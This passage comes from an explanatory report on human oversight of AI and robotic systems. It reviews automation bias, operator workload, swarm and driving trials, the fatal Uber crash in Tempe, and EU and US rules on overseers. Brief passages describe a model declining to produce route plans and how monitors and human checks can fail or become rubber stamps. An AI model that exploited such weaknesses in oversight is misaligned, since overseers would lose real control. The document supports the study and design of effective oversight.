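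Software that fails to raise an alarm adds to the problem. In the pathology and drone experiments, the software directed people to every case they had to judge. But an operator watching 20 robots may look closely only at those that send alerts, and miss one whose software has not detected a dangerous floor.

Automation can also reduce a person's ability to do the task. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the unusual cases it leaves to them. In the earlier floor example, if lack of practice gradually raised an operator's error rate from 3% to 7%, the operator would cause losses instead of preventing them, and nobody would notice unless the service kept testing the operator.

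The evidence that people who rely on AI lose their skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better design but report no new measurements. Some of the research they cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which is only distantly related to the ability to stop a robot. In the pathology experiment, more experienced professionals relied less on the AI, but this does not show that reliance reduces skill. Showing that would require studies of the same people over months or years.

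### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who form their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer have something to compare it with and may be less swayed by it. Neither 2026 experiment isolates this effect, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away. The drone experiment does show that deciding first is not enough by itself, since everyone in it did so and many still gave up right answers when the program disagreed.

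Making an independent judgement first also takes time. In the earlier queueing example, the average delay with ten robots was three minutes. If the first judgement adds a minute to each 90-second answer, the operator is busy 83% of the time and the average delay rises to 15 minutes. Under the penalties used in that example, each question would then lose 80 points. The robot's expected loss from deciding alone was also 80 points, so asking even an operator who never made a mistake would be no better than letting the robot decide.

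A rescue service could limit the burden by requiring a first judgement only for irreversible acts, such as moving a beam. The interface could show the commander the evidence, then reveal the robot's recommendation only after the commander has entered a decision.

Nguyen and colleagues propose, but did not test, a different kind of pause, in which the operator must match the AI's claim to specific evidence before confirming it. For a drone alert, the operator might have to find the unusual signal in a chart.

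### Feedback on results

People can learn when to trust a machine if they find out afterwards who was right. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to discover where the AI was weak.

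| Studies | g without feedback | g with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The values again compare the combination with the better partner, and the brackets give 95% credible intervals. The clearest result is that the combination did worse than the better partner when people received explanations without feedback. When people received both, the combination tended to do better than either partner, but this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

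Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people check whether the AI's explanations indicate correct answers. That would fit the drone experiment, where participants saw persuasive explanations and the paper reports no feedback on each alert. But none of the ten papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

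In three studies that had data for each decision, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they received informative signals, but not otherwise. This learning helps when the AI is usually right, but people could also learn to follow the AI in the rare cases where it is wrong, unless their training includes enough of those cases.

Robot operators often don't find out whether they were right to reroute a robot, so a rescue service could train them on recorded missions with known outcomes. Thirty cases at 90 seconds each would take 45 minutes, not counting the work of establishing the right answers. The cases could include a much larger number of serious errors than operators would see in a normal month, although operators might then expect errors too often in real missions.

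### Independent information

A second opinion is most useful when it is based on different information. Suppose a robot and an operator each judge whether a floor is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in 1%. When they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If the operator copies the robot, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time.

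With this protection, 18% of the decisions need a further check, such as a new camera image or a detour. A rescue service could accept that for floors that might collapse, but not for every turn in a corridor.

The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. If two estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √((1 + r)/2). The typical error falls by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only 5% if their correlation is 0.8. Berger and colleagues describe the gain from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented. A formula combines the two answers in that case, so the person does not decide how much to trust the machine.

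*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, however, that people and machines may rely on the same literature, data and assumptions, so their judgements may be correlated. An operator who sees only the robot's map will probably miss a collapsed stairwell that the robot missed. Calling a firefighter inside the building could help more than adding a second operator at the same screen.

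### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis instead gave each a different part of the task according to a fixed plan. They showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss.

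*AutoAnalysis* adds some support, with more augmentation and synergy in experiments that divided the work than in those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because the experiments also differed in other ways, and the team examined many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons.

If a robot team's operator only reports closed stairs and sets priorities, and the solver plans the routes, the operator has no reason to redraw a sound route. This removes one way of spoiling a right answer. But if the operator reports the wrong staircase as closed, the solver will plan around it, so the accuracy of each report matters more.

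Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate how well their current arrangements work. The article recommends randomised tests that compare people alone, AI alone and the combination. A rescue service could run recorded or simulated missions in all three ways and count lost robots and missed survivors separately from minor delays.

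## What trials with supervised robots and vehicles show

Few trials with robots and vehicles compare people alone, machines alone and the two together. Most compare a new system with an older one, or operators assisted by software with unassisted operators. Each accident investigation examines a single event. This evidence is therefore more useful for judging how much work operators can handle and when they fail to step in than for judging whether adding a person makes a robot safer.

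### Simulated robots in a nuclear plant

In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) ran the same simulated robots with and without a person. Teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots did jobs in a nuclear plant, such as mapping an area or moving barrels. Each request contained two or three tasks and failed if the robots did not finish them all within 60 seconds. If a robot failed at a task, the system gave it to another robot.

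In some runs, the robots worked without human involvement. In the "collaboration" runs, the operator took remote control of a randomly chosen robot to complete its task. In the "intervention" runs, the operator took a robot away for an unrelated job, so its task failed and another robot had to do it.

The table gives averages for the smallest and largest teams, over 40 runs with a central planner and 40 in which the robots bid for tasks. At most seven of the nine requests could succeed, because the system had no plan for the other two.

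| Person's role | Robots | Requests completed | Failed tasks | Time for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.85 | 8.9 | 263 seconds |
| Collaboration | 4 | 6.41 | 5.6 | 246 seconds |
| Intervention | 4 | 4.24 | 16.2 | 330 seconds |
| None | 10 | 6.39 | 6.4 | 240 seconds |
| Collaboration | 10 | 6.74 | 3.5 | 215 seconds |
| Intervention | 10 | 6.15 | 14.4 | 261 seconds |

In the simulation by Bolarinwa and colleagues, collaboration helps because they assumed that an operator at the controls cuts a task's difficulty to a third. A robot's chance of failure is the sum of its radiation dose and the task's difficulty, each on a scale up to 100, divided by 200. With a dose of 40 and a difficulty of 60, the robot fails 50% of the time alone and 30% of the time with an operator. No real operator took part, and the simulated one never hesitated, got tired or pressed the wrong button.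 The simulation shows how much a team would gain if remote control helped this much, but it doesn't test whether it helps that much in practice.

Intervention is also harmful by design, since the robot's original task always fails. The more useful finding is that intervention did less harm in larger teams. When a robot was taken away, a team of four completed about 1.6 fewer requests out of seven, but a team of ten completed only 0.24 fewer, because another robot could usually take over.

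Based on these results, the paper advises designers to avoid human intervention if they can. That goes too far, because the simulation doesn't count the value of the other work the operator needs the robot for. If the operator pulled a robot off a mapping task to reach an injured worker, the simulation would count the failed mapping task but not the rescue. A safer lesson is to keep a spare robot if operators are likely to need one.

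### A swarm planned by a language model, a solver and an operator

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a working system with people. In their largest simulation, one operator supervised 40 flying, driving and walking robots for 11 minutes while the robots fought fires, rescued casualties, contained leaks and repaired equipment in a chemical plant.

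The system plans in three stages. The first uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "whenever a robot detects a fire, the team eventually puts it out". A program turns these statements into a diagram of the permitted task orders and uses it to track the mission's progress. Next, a language model proposes the steps for each task, such as finding water, fetching it and spraying the fire. Finally, a solver assigns the steps to robots. This assignment problem is NP-hard, but the solver plans only a few tasks at a time and took 0.6 seconds on average.

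The operator can correct what the cameras have recognised, discuss a plan with the language model, move tasks between robots and mark areas to search, and nobody has to work out the whole schedule by hand.

The paper's abstract reports three large gains, each measured in a different way.

| Reported gain | Figures behind it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 132% more tasks completed | 72.6 tasks, up from 31.3 | LiP-LLM, the best of seven rival planning systems |
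| 77% fewer interventions | 0.79 interactions on average, down from 3.49 | Apparently manual planning, though the paper does not spell this out |
| 49% lower "physiological stress" | Volunteers' own ratings of their workload | Manual planning |

The 132% gain could come from the logic, the language model's instructions, the operator or all three, so it does not measure the value of the operator. LiP-LLM and Chen and colleagues' system both combine a language model with an optimiser, but their temporal planning and the rest of their designs differ. Chen and colleagues' system also had a human checker, and they do not describe LiP-LLM as having one.

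The abstract also mislabels the 49%. It comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt. The 18 volunteers also wore sensors for heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and from these measurements the paper reports only an 11.2% reduction in stress. Both figures compare volunteers who had the system with volunteers who planned by hand, so they show that software can ease the strain on an operator but don't measure whether the operator improves the software's decisions.

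One test comes closer to isolating the effect of human verification by removing it from the system. Without it, the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, and the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9. Taken at face value, verification raised the number of completed tasks by 70%, although planning took 15.2 seconds with it and 2.5 seconds without.

That 70% is best treated as provisional. The paper gives few details about who checked the plans or how much the results varied. The quality score measures how closely a plan matches one written by experts, so a checker who thinks like those experts would raise it almost automatically. The task counts also look odd, because in the same set of results a small Llama model that produced usable plans only 14% of the time completed 60 tasks, while GPT-5, which always produced usable plans, completed 44.

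In the paper's examples, people corrected the software's facts and improved its plan. In one, the software labelled a bottle of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and an expert's correction made it possible to treat a badly injured casualty. In another, the software classified green smoke as a useful resource until an expert reclassified it as a toxic gas fire. A better solver would not have supplied these missing facts. In a third example, the operator made the plan more efficient by swapping two robots' jobs. The paper does not report how often an operator's change made a plan worse.

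### Who should do the planning

The Southampton trials, described in *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2016), used a game called AtomicOrchid. Players on foot with mobile phones carried out rescue tasks outdoors while a simulated hazard spread. A planning program proposed which players should team up and what they should do. The players could accept or reject its proposals, and human commanders at a headquarters could also direct them.

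Teams that used the program completed more tasks, and worked more efficiently, than teams that divided the work entirely by themselves. The commanders stopped assigning most jobs and took on a more supervisory role. Ramchurn and colleagues warned that unchecked freedom to depart from the program's plans could lead to poor performance.

The trials are good evidence that a planning program helps people, since the comparison group had no program. They do not show whether the right to reject assignments helped, because every group had that right. To test this, the researchers could have let half the teams reject assignments and required the other half to follow them, except when a player was too tired or too far away to do so safely. Robots raise fewer difficulties of this kind because they do not reject jobs out of dislike for a partner, but they may fail to report that the path ahead is blocked.

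*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, looked at how much of the planning people should do themselves. In workshops, 226 master's students wrote instructions for a language model that planned a robot's route across a grid of 91 squares. In the first task, the robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order without hitting an obstacle. In the second, it had to visit them in a set order and never enter a square twice. The third task added a fourth checkpoint.

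Some students gave only the goal and the rules. Others did part of the model's work by listing at least three squares for the robot to pass through. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, produced a route that met every requirement. For the second and third tasks, the last two columns are calculated from the thesis's relative success rates.

| Task | All instructions | Explicit squares | Goal and rules only |
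|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints, any order | 51.5% | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| Three checkpoints, set order, no repeats | 33.7% | 39% | 34% |
| Four checkpoints, set order, no repeats | 22.0% | 35% | 15% |

Detailed directions made little difference on the easiest task, but on the hardest task they were associated with more than twice the success rate. Dicke concludes that people need to take back the planning when a task exceeds the model's abilities.

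But the students chose how to write their instructions, so this was not a controlled test of taking over. Those who worked out a route may have been better at spatial puzzles or more careful. Instructors had also recommended spatial hints before the second task, so the workshop does not show what untrained users would do. A stronger test would randomly assign students to give either a goal or a route.

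Even with explicit squares, about two-thirds of the plans for the hardest task failed. The results for each style do not separate routes that the student got wrong from correct routes that the model changed. The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, an ordinary search program, which could plan a route on such a small grid without the student or the language model. The students' success is weak evidence for having an operator do the search in a real building.

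In the thesis, the model declined to produce a plan in 15.9% of cases on the hardest task, compared with 5.1% on the first two. A refusal causes a delay rather than the collision that a faulty plan can cause. On the easiest task, the reasoning model planned a route through an obstacle in 31.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older model without built-in reasoning. A program found these collisions by comparing each route with the map, without needing a human in the loop.

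### How many robots one person can supervise

Chen and colleagues cite evidence that an operator's performance can drop sharply with more than about three robots. In a review, Bolarinwa and colleagues describe Humann and Pollard's simulation of surveillance drones, which also found that one operator could effectively control up to three. Field trials by the US military research agency DARPA involved far more robots.

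Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the last of these exercises in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* One commander directed a mixed swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots at a military training site built to resemble a town. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from several components, including mental and physical effort. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

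The two findings can both be true, because the limit depends on how often each robot needs attention. An operator with three robots can give each one 20 seconds a minute. With 100 robots, each gets an average of 0.6 seconds a minute, so the operator has to give orders to whole groups and leave the details to software. For example, a commander can send 30 drones to survey a street but could not approve a separate route for each one.

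Completing the mission is also a weaker test than catching a machine's errors. The DARPA trial showed that one person can direct more than 100 robots in an exercise, but it did not compare the commander with an autonomous swarm or measure how often an overloaded commander would notice a robot about to do something dangerous. It therefore gives little support for relying on one person as a safety check on each robot.

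An operator who intervenes less often can still be very busy. In the 11-minute swarm simulation by Chen and colleagues, the operator performed 140 actions on the interface, or about one every five seconds. Many of these confirmed or corrected what the robots had detected. At that pace, the operator has little time to consider whether the map is wrong or a casualty needs something the plan does not provide.

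In the same team's physical trial, three operators shared eight robots in a model industrial plant of 16 by 14 metres. Each operator intervened 16 times in ten minutes, and the robots completed all eight tasks. This is encouraging, but the trial had fewer than three robots per operator, so it did not test the scale of the simulation. A motion-capture system also tracked the robots' positions and the network kept them in constant contact, neither of which an operator outside a collapsed building would have.

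Practice may raise the number of robots a person can handle. The swarm volunteers' success rate rose from 59.4% to 87.6% as they gained experience with the system. Only three of the 18 had relevant professional expertise. They intervened more often than the others, an average of 1.1 times compared with 0.3, and produced better plans. Few interventions can therefore mean either that the software works well or that the operator does not know what to correct.

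### When people follow a robot that makes mistakes

Even an operator with a single robot and nothing else to do may fail to correct it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly on the way. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then directed each person towards an exit they had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

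All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The experiment shows how readily people can defer to a robot under pressure. But its participants were not trained operators, and some may have reasonably assumed that an emergency robot in a university building would lead them to a safer exit, since people in an unfamiliar building often have less information than its safety systems. A trained rescue worker with a floor plan might have left by the known exit. The experiment also tested only one kind of situation, in which following the robot was easy and disobeying it meant deciding alone in the smoke.

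Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, cite a similar explanation, that people may assume automation has information they lack, even after seeing it fail. They tested a remedy in which people learn about the situation before judging a machine's plan. Participants decided online whether a simulated probe should land on Mars, with 90 people in each of two phases. The AI adviser was always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second.

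Some participants saw only charts of the proposed landing. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. Everyone recorded a decision before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own. Those with the extra information made better first and final decisions and were better at recognising the conditions in which the AI failed.

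This supports the earlier suggestion to show a commander the evidence before the robot's recommendation, but the participants had no time limit and faced no smoke or fire alarm.

### Watching the road without acting

Drivers can fail to take over even while they look directly at a hazard. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this for Volvo on a closed track (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automated car did not avoid it.

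Of 76 drivers who received instructions or reminders about supervising the car, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that some drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

A camera that monitors the driver's eyes would have classified these people as paying attention. Similarly, a record that a robot operator opened the video and looked at it for ten seconds is poor evidence that they understood what the robot was about to do.

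The other 72% of drivers avoided the object, and the automated car alone would have hit it every time. So h, the share of machine errors that the person corrects in the earlier rule for human correction, was 0.72. The trial did not measure s, how often drivers spoil a correct decision, for example by swerving when the car is already braking safely. The drivers also supervised the car for only half an hour, so h might be lower after months without a hazard.

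### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what went wrong.

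The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such a case, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

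The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against complacency. A few months before the collision, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

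The car also came with Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the collision with that system on. It prevented the impact in 17 of 20 versions and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

As in the Cruise accident, the software had wrong information about a person, and NP-hardness played no part. But in Tempe, an operator was already in a position to act and could have saved Herzberg. Uber's reliance on that operator also helps explain why the software did so little in the final second. Investigators judging the effect of a human supervisor therefore have to ask which automatic protections the designers left out because they expected a person to provide them. A search robot with a human watcher should still stop by itself when its wheels meet an obstacle.

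### What the trials measure

The studies differ in what they count as success and in what they compare.

| Trial | Main outcome | Comparison | Machine-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolarinwa and colleagues | Completed requests and speed | No person, collaboration, intervention | Yes, but the person is simulated too |
| Chen and colleagues | Completed tasks, speed and workload | Other planners and manual planning | One test without human checks |
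| Ramchurn and colleagues | Completed tasks and efficiency | Teams without the planning program | No |
| Dicke | Routes that obey the rules | Styles of instruction, two models | No, every plan starts from a person's instruction |
| Adams and colleagues | Workload and completed missions | None | No |
| Robinette and colleagues | Whether people follow the robot | Good or bad earlier guidance | No |
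| Srivastava and colleagues | Correct decisions | Amount of information, reliability of the AI | Yes, the AI's accuracy is fixed |
| Victor and colleagues | Collisions | Reminders and instructions | Implied, since the car would not have avoided the object |

Only the Volvo trial counted collisions with real vehicles. The Delft thesis also counted collisions, but only in planned routes on a grid. The swarm and disaster-response trials mostly measured how much work a team finished, which can rise while safety falls. For example, a robot team that rescues ten people and injures one has completed more tasks than a team that rescues eight and injures nobody.

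As in the general meta-analysis, showing that people do better with software than without it does not show that the operator improves on the software alone. Neither Ramchurn and colleagues nor the workload comparison with the swarm volunteers included a machine-only control to test this.

### What can be inferred about the person's effect

The Volvo trial supports the strongest causal claim, though a narrow one. When a reliable car fails to respond to a visible object on a test track, the driver prevents most collisions, but more than a quarter still happen. The verification test in the swarm study suggests that an operator can also increase the number of completed tasks by correcting a language model and a camera system. The size of this effect is uncertain and would probably shrink with better software.

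None of the trials shows whether requiring human approval at critical decision points reduces serious harm over many real missions.

Researchers could measure the effect of operator approval by using the same robots for all missions and randomly choosing which missions require approval. The machine-only group would need to keep every automatic protection, and both groups would need the same deadline so that the results reflect any delay the operator causes. A third group could have an operator who supplies facts before planning but does not approve the resulting plan. This would separate the value of the operator's knowledge from the value of a final veto.

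Serious accidents should be rare, which makes it hard to measure how many of them supervision prevents. If unsupervised robots caused one serious accident in every 1,000 missions and an operator prevented half of these accidents, a trial would need about 47,000 missions with an operator and 47,000 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No rescue service could run that many missions, or ethically leave a robot unsupervised near survivors just to complete the comparison.

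Simulations with deliberate faults need far fewer missions. If operators caught half of the faults, researchers could estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points from 100 faulty missions. They would also need many missions without faults to measure how often operators stop a sound plan, and would have to keep faults rare enough that operators do not expect one every few minutes. They could then combine both rates with the robot's actual error record to estimate the effect on real missions, if operators behave the same way when the danger is real.

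## What laws and official policies require of the human overseer

Trials can show whether a supervisor prevents errors, but a law may require one so that somebody is accountable for what the robot does. An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no summarises the usual argument that an AI system cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so a person must. The argument applies even if the person is less accurate than the machine.

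Suppose a rescue service has to judge which beams its robots can safely remove. Its software gets 2% of these decisions wrong and its commander 3%. Over 1,000 beams, the commander would make ten more errors, so the deferral rule favours the software. But if a ceiling falls on a survivor, the family and the courts will ask why the service took the risk. If the commander made the decision, she can explain what she knew, and she can lose her post or face charges. If the software made it, the service can supply a log of the calculations, but nobody can dismiss the software or collect compensation from it.

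Ten more errors is a lot to accept for the sake of having someone to hold responsible, and a service can often avoid them. The chief can be held responsible for the policy of letting software assess beams, and the manufacturer can be held responsible for defects. Accountability therefore requires a named person or organisation with real power over the system, but not necessarily a commander's signature for every beam. Some people also believe that only a human should decide to take a life, whatever the error rates, which gives them a reason to have a person make the decision itself, most obviously with weapons.

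### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities an overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

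| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a search robot |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The operator knows that dust on the camera makes the robot misjudge floors, and can see when the lens is dirty |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The operator has practised on cases in which the robot was confident and wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The operator knows that a small optimality gap describes the route, not the safety of the stairs |
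| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The commander can reject the robot's plan and send a human team |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop button makes the robot hold a beam instead of dropping it |

Most high-risk systems can meet Article 14 with a human on the loop, because the article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, for example by a patrol robot that recognises faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the robot's user acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

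The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* notes that Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. For example, the manufacturer of a search robot would build the safe stop and explain when the camera is unreliable. The rescue service would choose and train the commander and let her stop a mission without asking a superior.

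Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves the choice of overseer to the deployer, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers advice on the oversight requirement in Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*. McClune therefore overstates the gap in the opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026), which complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement.

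A more serious weakness is that Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A regulator could argue that someone who catches almost none is not overseeing the system "effectively", but would have to choose the threshold. Awareness of automation bias also offers little protection by itself. The drivers in the Volvo trial knew their car had limits, but 28% still hit the object.

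### When the duties start, and for which robots

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and a year later for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

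| Robot or program | Why it can be high-risk | How the oversight rules apply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks emergency calls for dispatch | The AI Act lists this use | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Patrol robot that identifies faces from a distance | The AI Act lists this use | Directly, with the two-person check | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot | Medical-device law covers it | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
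| Factory arm or warehouse robot | The Machinery Regulation covers it | Through requirements that the Commission must add to that regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Drone or driverless car | Aviation or vehicle law covers it | Through later rules for each sector | No single date |

A robot in the last three rows is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

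Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied directly to machinery. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws to which most of the AI Act does not apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a consistent level of protection. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two. Until the Commission adopts the new text, a factory cannot know exactly what the law will require of the person supervising a robot arm.

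This classification does not depend on computational difficulty. Under the amended Act, AI that only optimises performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A solver that shortens warehouse routes would normally fall outside the rules, however hard its routing problem is, as long as separate sensors prevent collisions. The solver counts as a safety component if its plan is the only thing that keeps two heavy robots from crushing a worker. A simple program that stops a robot when someone steps in front of it also counts as one.

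If a model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the company can keep selling it without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. However, older systems intended for public authorities, such as a public rescue service's dispatch program, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Judgment over the use of force

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

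The directive's wording is flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A ship's commander could exercise judgment over a system that shoots down incoming missiles by deciding when to switch it on, where it may fire and for how long. Nobody could approve each shot in the seconds available. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the commander's limits, the directive requires it to break off or obtain further input from an operator. A rescue commander could give similar advance instructions to robots that may lose contact.

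The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to an official quoted by Breaking Defense.

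The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 edition appears to remain in effect. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions because people often confuse the directive's categories. This confusion matters for oversight because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets, while the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon watches the weapon select them and can call off the attack.

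### Approval at irreversible steps

Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, comes closest to reserving critical decisions for people. According to Digi.no, people approve an agent's actions only at critical and irreversible choices. Technical limits restrict what the agent may do in between, and "watchdog" agents monitor it and raise an alarm when it behaves unexpectedly.

A search robot under such a scheme could explore open rooms by itself and ask the operator before moving a beam, which would also shorten the operator's queue of requests.

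However, the robot must detect that it has reached a critical step. The Cruise taxi recorded a side impact when it had hit a woman head-on, so a rule such as "ask before moving if someone may be under the car" might not have triggered a request. A watchdog that used the same faulty record would probably have missed the danger too. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring approval after an event that is easier to detect, such as the collision itself.

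### Responsibility without control

The scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms require of them. Such a policy can make a flawed system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. It can also let the agency and the vendor escape responsibility when that person fails.

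Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, despite having little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose robots send an operator 120 requests for approval in an hour, and properly checking the images for each request takes two minutes. The operator can check only 30 of them in that hour. If the operator approves one of the other 90 unchecked and it leads to a collapse, the log will have the operator's name beside the approval, but no record that the service had made a proper check impossible.

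*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process. If that person routinely lets everything through, the gate provides no oversight. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An organisation that pays for many human checks may therefore not be getting them.

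After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death or reduced the harm. But she had no control over Uber's decisions about emergency braking and staffing.

Green's objection applies less well to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because Article 14 is meant to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including accuracy and robustness. Under the Act, a provider cannot excuse a dangerous robot by adding a supervisor, but to enforce this, a regulator would have to notice when a supervisor has replaced an automatic protection, as happened in Tempe.

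The evidence shows that human oversight works in some conditions and fails in others, so a law that requires a human overseer without examining those conditions may achieve little. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and says there is no evidence that oversight works. This is too strong, since most of the Volvo drivers did avoid the object.

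### Making the institution prove that oversight works

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify the use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review that case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set a compatible standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having an overseer is not enough.

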